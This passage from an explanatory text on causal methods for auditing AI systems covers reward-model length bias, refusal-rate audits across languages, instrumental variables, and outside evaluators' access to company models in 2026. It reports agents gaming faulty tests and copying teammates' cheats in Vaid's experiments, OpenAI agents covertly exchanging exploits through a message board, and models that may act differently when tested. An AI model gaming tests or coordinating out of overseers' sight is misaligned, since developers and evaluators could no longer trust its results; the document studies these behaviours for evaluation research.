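Removing the influence of length can make a reward model less accurate, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two such corrections lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

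If annotators are still available, collecting new randomised comparisons is the better remedy. Developers could have a model write four versions of each answer, long and short, each with and without sources, and randomly choose which versions an annotator compares. They would still have to check that the versions differ only as intended. They could then use a few thousand of these comparisons to estimate how much to correct a much larger set of old ones.

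Some biases are even easier to randomise, such as the effect of speed on which answers people prefer. The French government's website *compar:IA* collects people's choices between the answers of different language models. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that length, tone and speed may all sway users and that such effects are hard to eliminate during collection, and it releases the data so that others can analyse the biases afterwards. But if slower models also tend to give better answers, the existing data may contain few fast, good answers for comparison. Adding a random delay to some answers would help separate the effect of speed from that of quality.

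Users' aims are harder to adjust for, because the records rarely include them. A programmer may ask about code and prefer short answers, while a student asks about history and prefers long ones. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats such aims as hidden confounders and argues for planned interventions in data collection over changes to the reward model's architecture. Giving the same prompts to randomly chosen annotators would remove the link between what people ask and what they like.

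New human ratings don't help when the preference for length comes from an automatic grader. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training in which a model scores answers against a checklist. Items that give credit for including something carried 90.2% of the checklist's weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. Developers can test that grader directly by padding an answer with irrelevant text and scoring it again.

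## Auditing a model from outside or from past records

Outside auditors usually can't patch a model's activations or retrain it, but they may not need an observational formula if they can send the model their own inputs. An auditor with black-box access chooses each prompt, so no hidden cause can influence which prompt the model receives. An auditor who has only a file of past conversations lacks this control, because users decided what to ask and in which language, for reasons the file may not contain.

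### Experiments with black-box access

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot refuses more requests in language B than in language A. The auditor can have 1,000 medical questions translated so that each exists in both languages, then send both versions from new accounts in random order. The random order prevents a software update halfway through from affecting one language more than the other.

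In a hypothetical result, the chatbot refuses 170 of the 1,000 questions in both languages, 30 only in A and 70 only in B. The refusal rates are 20% and 24%, so the effect of the language is 4 percentage points. Pairing the questions makes this estimate more precise, because a question that the model would refuse in any language can't create a difference by chance. The standard error is about 1 point, compared with almost 2 if the auditor had sent a separate set of 1,000 questions in each language.

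The translation must change only the language, as in any test that rewrites prompts to change one concept. Other aspects, such as a user's earlier messages, are easier to control. If the auditor thinks those messages matter, they can put a short conversation about something else before a random half of the pairs. OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same when comparing two systems.

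The result applies to the current version of the chatbot and to questions like those on the list. The result may also differ from what ordinary users experience if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The auditor can address each of these limits by sending better prompts, so back-door adjustment is unnecessary.

### A log of refusals

Now suppose that the auditor can't send any prompts and has only a log of 2,000 past requests, again with invented figures.

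| | Chat | Medical | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 2% refused (18 of 900) | 20% (20 of 100) | 3.8% (38 of 1,000) |
| Language B | 2% refused (10 of 500) | 24% (120 of 500) | 13% (130 of 1,000) |

The raw gap is 9.2 points. Most of it comes from the topics, since half of the requests in B are medical, compared with a tenth of those in A. Back-door adjustment gives both languages the mix of topics in the whole log, which is 70% chat and 30% medical:

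- Language A: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%
- Language B: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 24% = 8.6%

The adjusted gap is 1.2 points. The raw gap correctly measures how much more often the model refuses people who write in B, but it doesn't show whether the model would treat the same request differently in the other language.

The log is also too small to establish a gap of 1.2 points. Because it contains only 100 medical requests in A, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 4.0. A log a hundred times as large would narrow the interval to 0.9–1.5, but an auditor still couldn't tell from it whether topic is the only confounder.

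User history could be another confounder. Suppose the service is stricter with accounts that have been warned for misuse, and the log doesn't record warnings. In both languages, it refuses 10% of medical requests from users without a warning and 50% from users with one. If users with a warning send 25% of the medical requests in A and 35% of those in B, the refusal rates are 20% and 24%, as in the log, even though language has no effect. If their share in B were 40%, the same rules would produce a refusal rate of 26%, so the 24% in the log would mean that the service was slightly more lenient in B.

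Requests labeled "medical" may also differ between A and B. If users ask mostly about headaches in A and mostly about drug doses in B, the two groups of medical requests aren't comparable.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest version, the hidden trait raises refusals by the same amount in both languages, and the false gap that it creates is

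false gap = (increase in refusals due to the trait) × (difference in how common the trait is)

The gap among medical requests is 4 points, so a trait could explain all of it in any of these cases:

| The trait raises refusals by | Its share must be higher in B by |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 points |
| 40 points | 10 points |
| 80 points | 5 points |

An auditor has to judge whether such a trait is plausible, and can use a recorded variable as a guide. A medical topic raises refusals by about 20 points and is 40 points more common in B, which accounts for the 8 points that adjustment removed. A hidden trait half as strong would remove the rest of the difference. The log is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the languages differently.

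The conclusion would be much firmer if the refusal rates for medical requests were 20% and 60%, because even a trait that raised refusals by 80 percentage points would have to be 50 points more common in B to explain the gap.

A sensitivity analysis gives the auditor a precise question to ask the company, though it can't show whether the trait exists. The company may be able to count the warnings in each language without handing over anybody's account.

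### A random rollout as an instrument

Records sometimes contain an experiment that the company ran for its own reasons. For example, a company may offer a new model to a random group of users first, to find faults before everybody has it. Suppose 70% of this group use the new model, while 10% of the other users reach it some other way. Over the next month, 11% of the random group and 8% of the other users complain about harmful advice.

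Comparing people who used the new model with people who didn't would be misleading, because keen users may both try new models and complain more. The random offer avoids this. It raised use by 60 points and complaints by 3 points, so the instrumental estimate is

3 / 0.60 = 5 points

With 10,000 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.6 to 6.4. The estimate depends on these assumptions:

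- **Relevance.** The offer changes how many people use the new model, as the 60 points confirm.
- **Independence.** The company really chose at random, and the records keep all users in their original group, including those who later closed their accounts.
- **Exclusion.** The offer affects complaints only through use of the new model. An email that announced the model and also explained how to complain would violate this. If the email alone added 1 point, the correct estimate would be (3 − 1)/0.60 = 3.3.
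- **Monotonicity.** Nobody avoids the new model because the company offered it to them.
- **No spillover.** One person's offer doesn't affect another person's complaints, as it might if colleagues shared the new model's answers.

The 5 points are the average effect on the 60% of users whom the offer moved to the new model. The effect may differ for the 10% who would have found the model anyway and the 30% who ignored the offer. The 3-point difference is the effect of making the offer, and interpreting it this way requires neither exclusion nor monotonicity. An auditor who wants to know what the rollout did to complaints can report the 3 points.

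### What front-door adjustment would require

In an audit, the front-door formula needs a recorded step that carries the whole effect of the cause and that the hidden confounder doesn't influence directly. The refusal log has no good candidate. A safety filter's score for each request doesn't carry the whole effect, because the model also reads the request itself, and the language of the request can affect the answer without changing the score. If the filter uses past warnings, the hidden user history also affects the score.

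The formula could work for a question about subscription plans. Users choose their plans, so unrecorded causes affect both their plan and what they ask. Suppose a router randomly sends 20% of free-plan requests and 80% of paid-plan requests to a larger model. An analyst compares the two models within each plan and averages the results over all requests. If the larger model's refusal rate is 4 points lower, moving everyone from the free plan to the paid one would lower the overall refusal rate by (0.80 − 0.20) × 4 = 2.4 points.

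This is correct only if the plans differ in nothing else that affects refusals, such as standing instructions or memory of earlier conversations. The router also has to ignore the content of the request. If it sends difficult questions to the larger model, difficulty confounds the comparison of the models. If the router picks at random, its choices already amount to a randomized experiment on the two models, and the formula only multiplies the difference in their refusal rates by the change in their shares. It isn't clear that any published audit has met these conditions.

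### When the developer has only records

A developer with the weights can answer the question about languages by experiment, just as an outsider with black-box access can. But some questions leave even the developer dependent on records:

- **Retired versions.** If nobody kept the weights of an old model, or the software that ran it, only its past outputs remain.
- **Missing context.** A chatbot's answer depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, and often on which of several models the router chose. If the log lacks these, sending the same message again tests a different input.
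- **Effects on people.** The weights determine what a model writes, but not whether a reader follows its advice or files a complaint.
- **Incidents.** When AI agents have acted on live websites and on each other, a rerun will meet different pages, different timing and different random choices.

If a log doesn't show which of two models answered a message, for example, the developer can still run a partial experiment by giving the message to both and reporting the range of results. For future questions, keeping the old weights, system prompts and routing decisions is much more reliable than trying to adjust for them later. This also applies to unreleased versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught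 recent incidents that arose much earlier in development.

One of these incidents shows how hard it is to measure influence from records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages through a message board, and some used exploits that others had suggested. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it is still unclear how strongly cheating spread from agent to agent, and that agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. An agent's inclination to cheat would then be a common cause of its reading the board and of its later behaviour.

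### Setting exposure and watching it spread

Experiments on cheating among AI agents let us compare the two kinds of evidence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which correct code failed one of the visible tests because the test was faulty. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit the test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

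In one experiment, Vaid planted a record of teammates' work containing zero to three cheats labelled as accepted. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. Because the experimenter chose what each agent saw, neither the agent's inclination nor the difficulty of its problem influenced its exposure, so the 52-point difference is a causal effect. The effect was 77 points for GPT-4.1, which started at 9%, and 41 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, which started at 17%. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

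The gap was much larger when the records came from live teammates. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Confounding by the problem probably explains at least part of the increase. Some problems probably make cheating easier or more tempting, so an agent working on one of them is more likely both to have a teammate that cheated and to cheat itself. The two experiments may also have differed in other ways, so the extra 38 points aren't an exact measure of the bias.

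The comparison of neighbours comes from a third experiment, in which Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Among agents with at least one neighbour that cheated, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

Those two figures do not come from randomised exposure. Vaid placed one cheater among 64 honest agents in each network, and varied how the agents were connected and whether the honest ones posted warnings. Most of the other cheating neighbours started cheating during the experiment. Anything that made cheating more common in part of the data could therefore raise both the number of cheating neighbours and an agent's own chance of cheating.

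The warnings are one such factor. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without them. The programming problem is another, because none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. If the 44% and 2% rates combine both problems, agents on the second problem lower the rate in the group without cheating neighbours for reasons unrelated to their neighbours.

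The planted cheater can't directly explain most of the early cheating either. Each network had 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, and at most six of them, about 3%, could see the planted cheat. Yet 11% cheated in the first round after it. A further experiment suggests that seeing teammates fail can also lead agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated even though there was no cheat to copy, compared with 0% of agents with an empty record.

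Cheating can still spread, since the planted records show that exposure to it has a large effect. But the 42-point difference between the two groups of neighbours doesn't measure that effect. A better estimate from the networks would compare the planted cheater's neighbours with other agents in the same network in the first round, before the cheating had time to spread. With at most 72 exposed agents, this estimate would be imprecise. The comparison between networks with and without warnings is already experimental, although it covers only a few networks.

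Vaid's experiments could also separate influences that always occur together in ordinary records. An automatic check labelled code as accepted whenever it passed the visible tests. Successful cheats pass those tests, so live records contain none labelled as rejected, and positivity fails for the label. Vaid solved this by planting the records. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying of the same cheat from 96% to 68%. Agents therefore responded to the approval, but most copied the cheat even without it.

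### An audit of AI's effect on research

Sometimes the supposed cause is a change across a whole company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied whether using AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies largely on the company's records because nobody can rerun the same months at Anthropic without AI.

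*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies.

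Attributing the measured acceleration to AI requires ruling out other changes over the same period. METR was confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in computing power, did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If we read this as a share of the increase, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

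This is a before-and-after comparison with checks on rival explanations, and the published summary of the findings doesn't present it as an application of the back-door formula. But it has the same weakness. A new research method that arrived in the same months could account for some of the 80%, much as user history could account for the gap in refusals. If AI had helped to find that method, the method would be part of the effect of AI assistance, which would also make the two hard to separate.

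Anthropic could answer a narrower question with an experiment. It could randomly assign some projects to go without AI tools for a month and compare their progress with the rest. The result would apply to those projects and today's tools, whereas METR asked about the whole company over the past year, but it would still be a useful check on the estimate.

### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

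An outside evaluator can use only the methods that the company's terms allow. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders often received limited access to models, little information and little time. In a pilot soon afterwards, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

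Some evaluators have had access only to documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment for METR, is based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions. Such reviewers can criticise an analysis, but they cannot adjust the data differently or run their own tests.

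Anthropic has since changed its terms. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has "employee-like" access and will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto the assessments but can require narrow redactions. It was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, offers model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems "based on what each evaluation needs". Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other three pilots combine experiments with records:

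| Evaluator | Models it can test | Records it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | Training data, evaluation results and behaviour that monitors flagged |
| METR | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |

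Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly what limited their work. The team will examine claims that need different kinds of evidence. It can find out whether strong tests can make a model work against its developers by running such tests. But whether it can find out if models have already tried this during internal use depends on how complete the records are, because no adjustment formula can recover an attempt that the monitors never recorded.

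These terms fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. If Transluce finds that the transcripts leave out a confounder, it may need OpenAI's permission to get the missing data. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

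Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to share its evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about research speed. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Outsiders can't test how much a different choice of adjustments would change the 80%.
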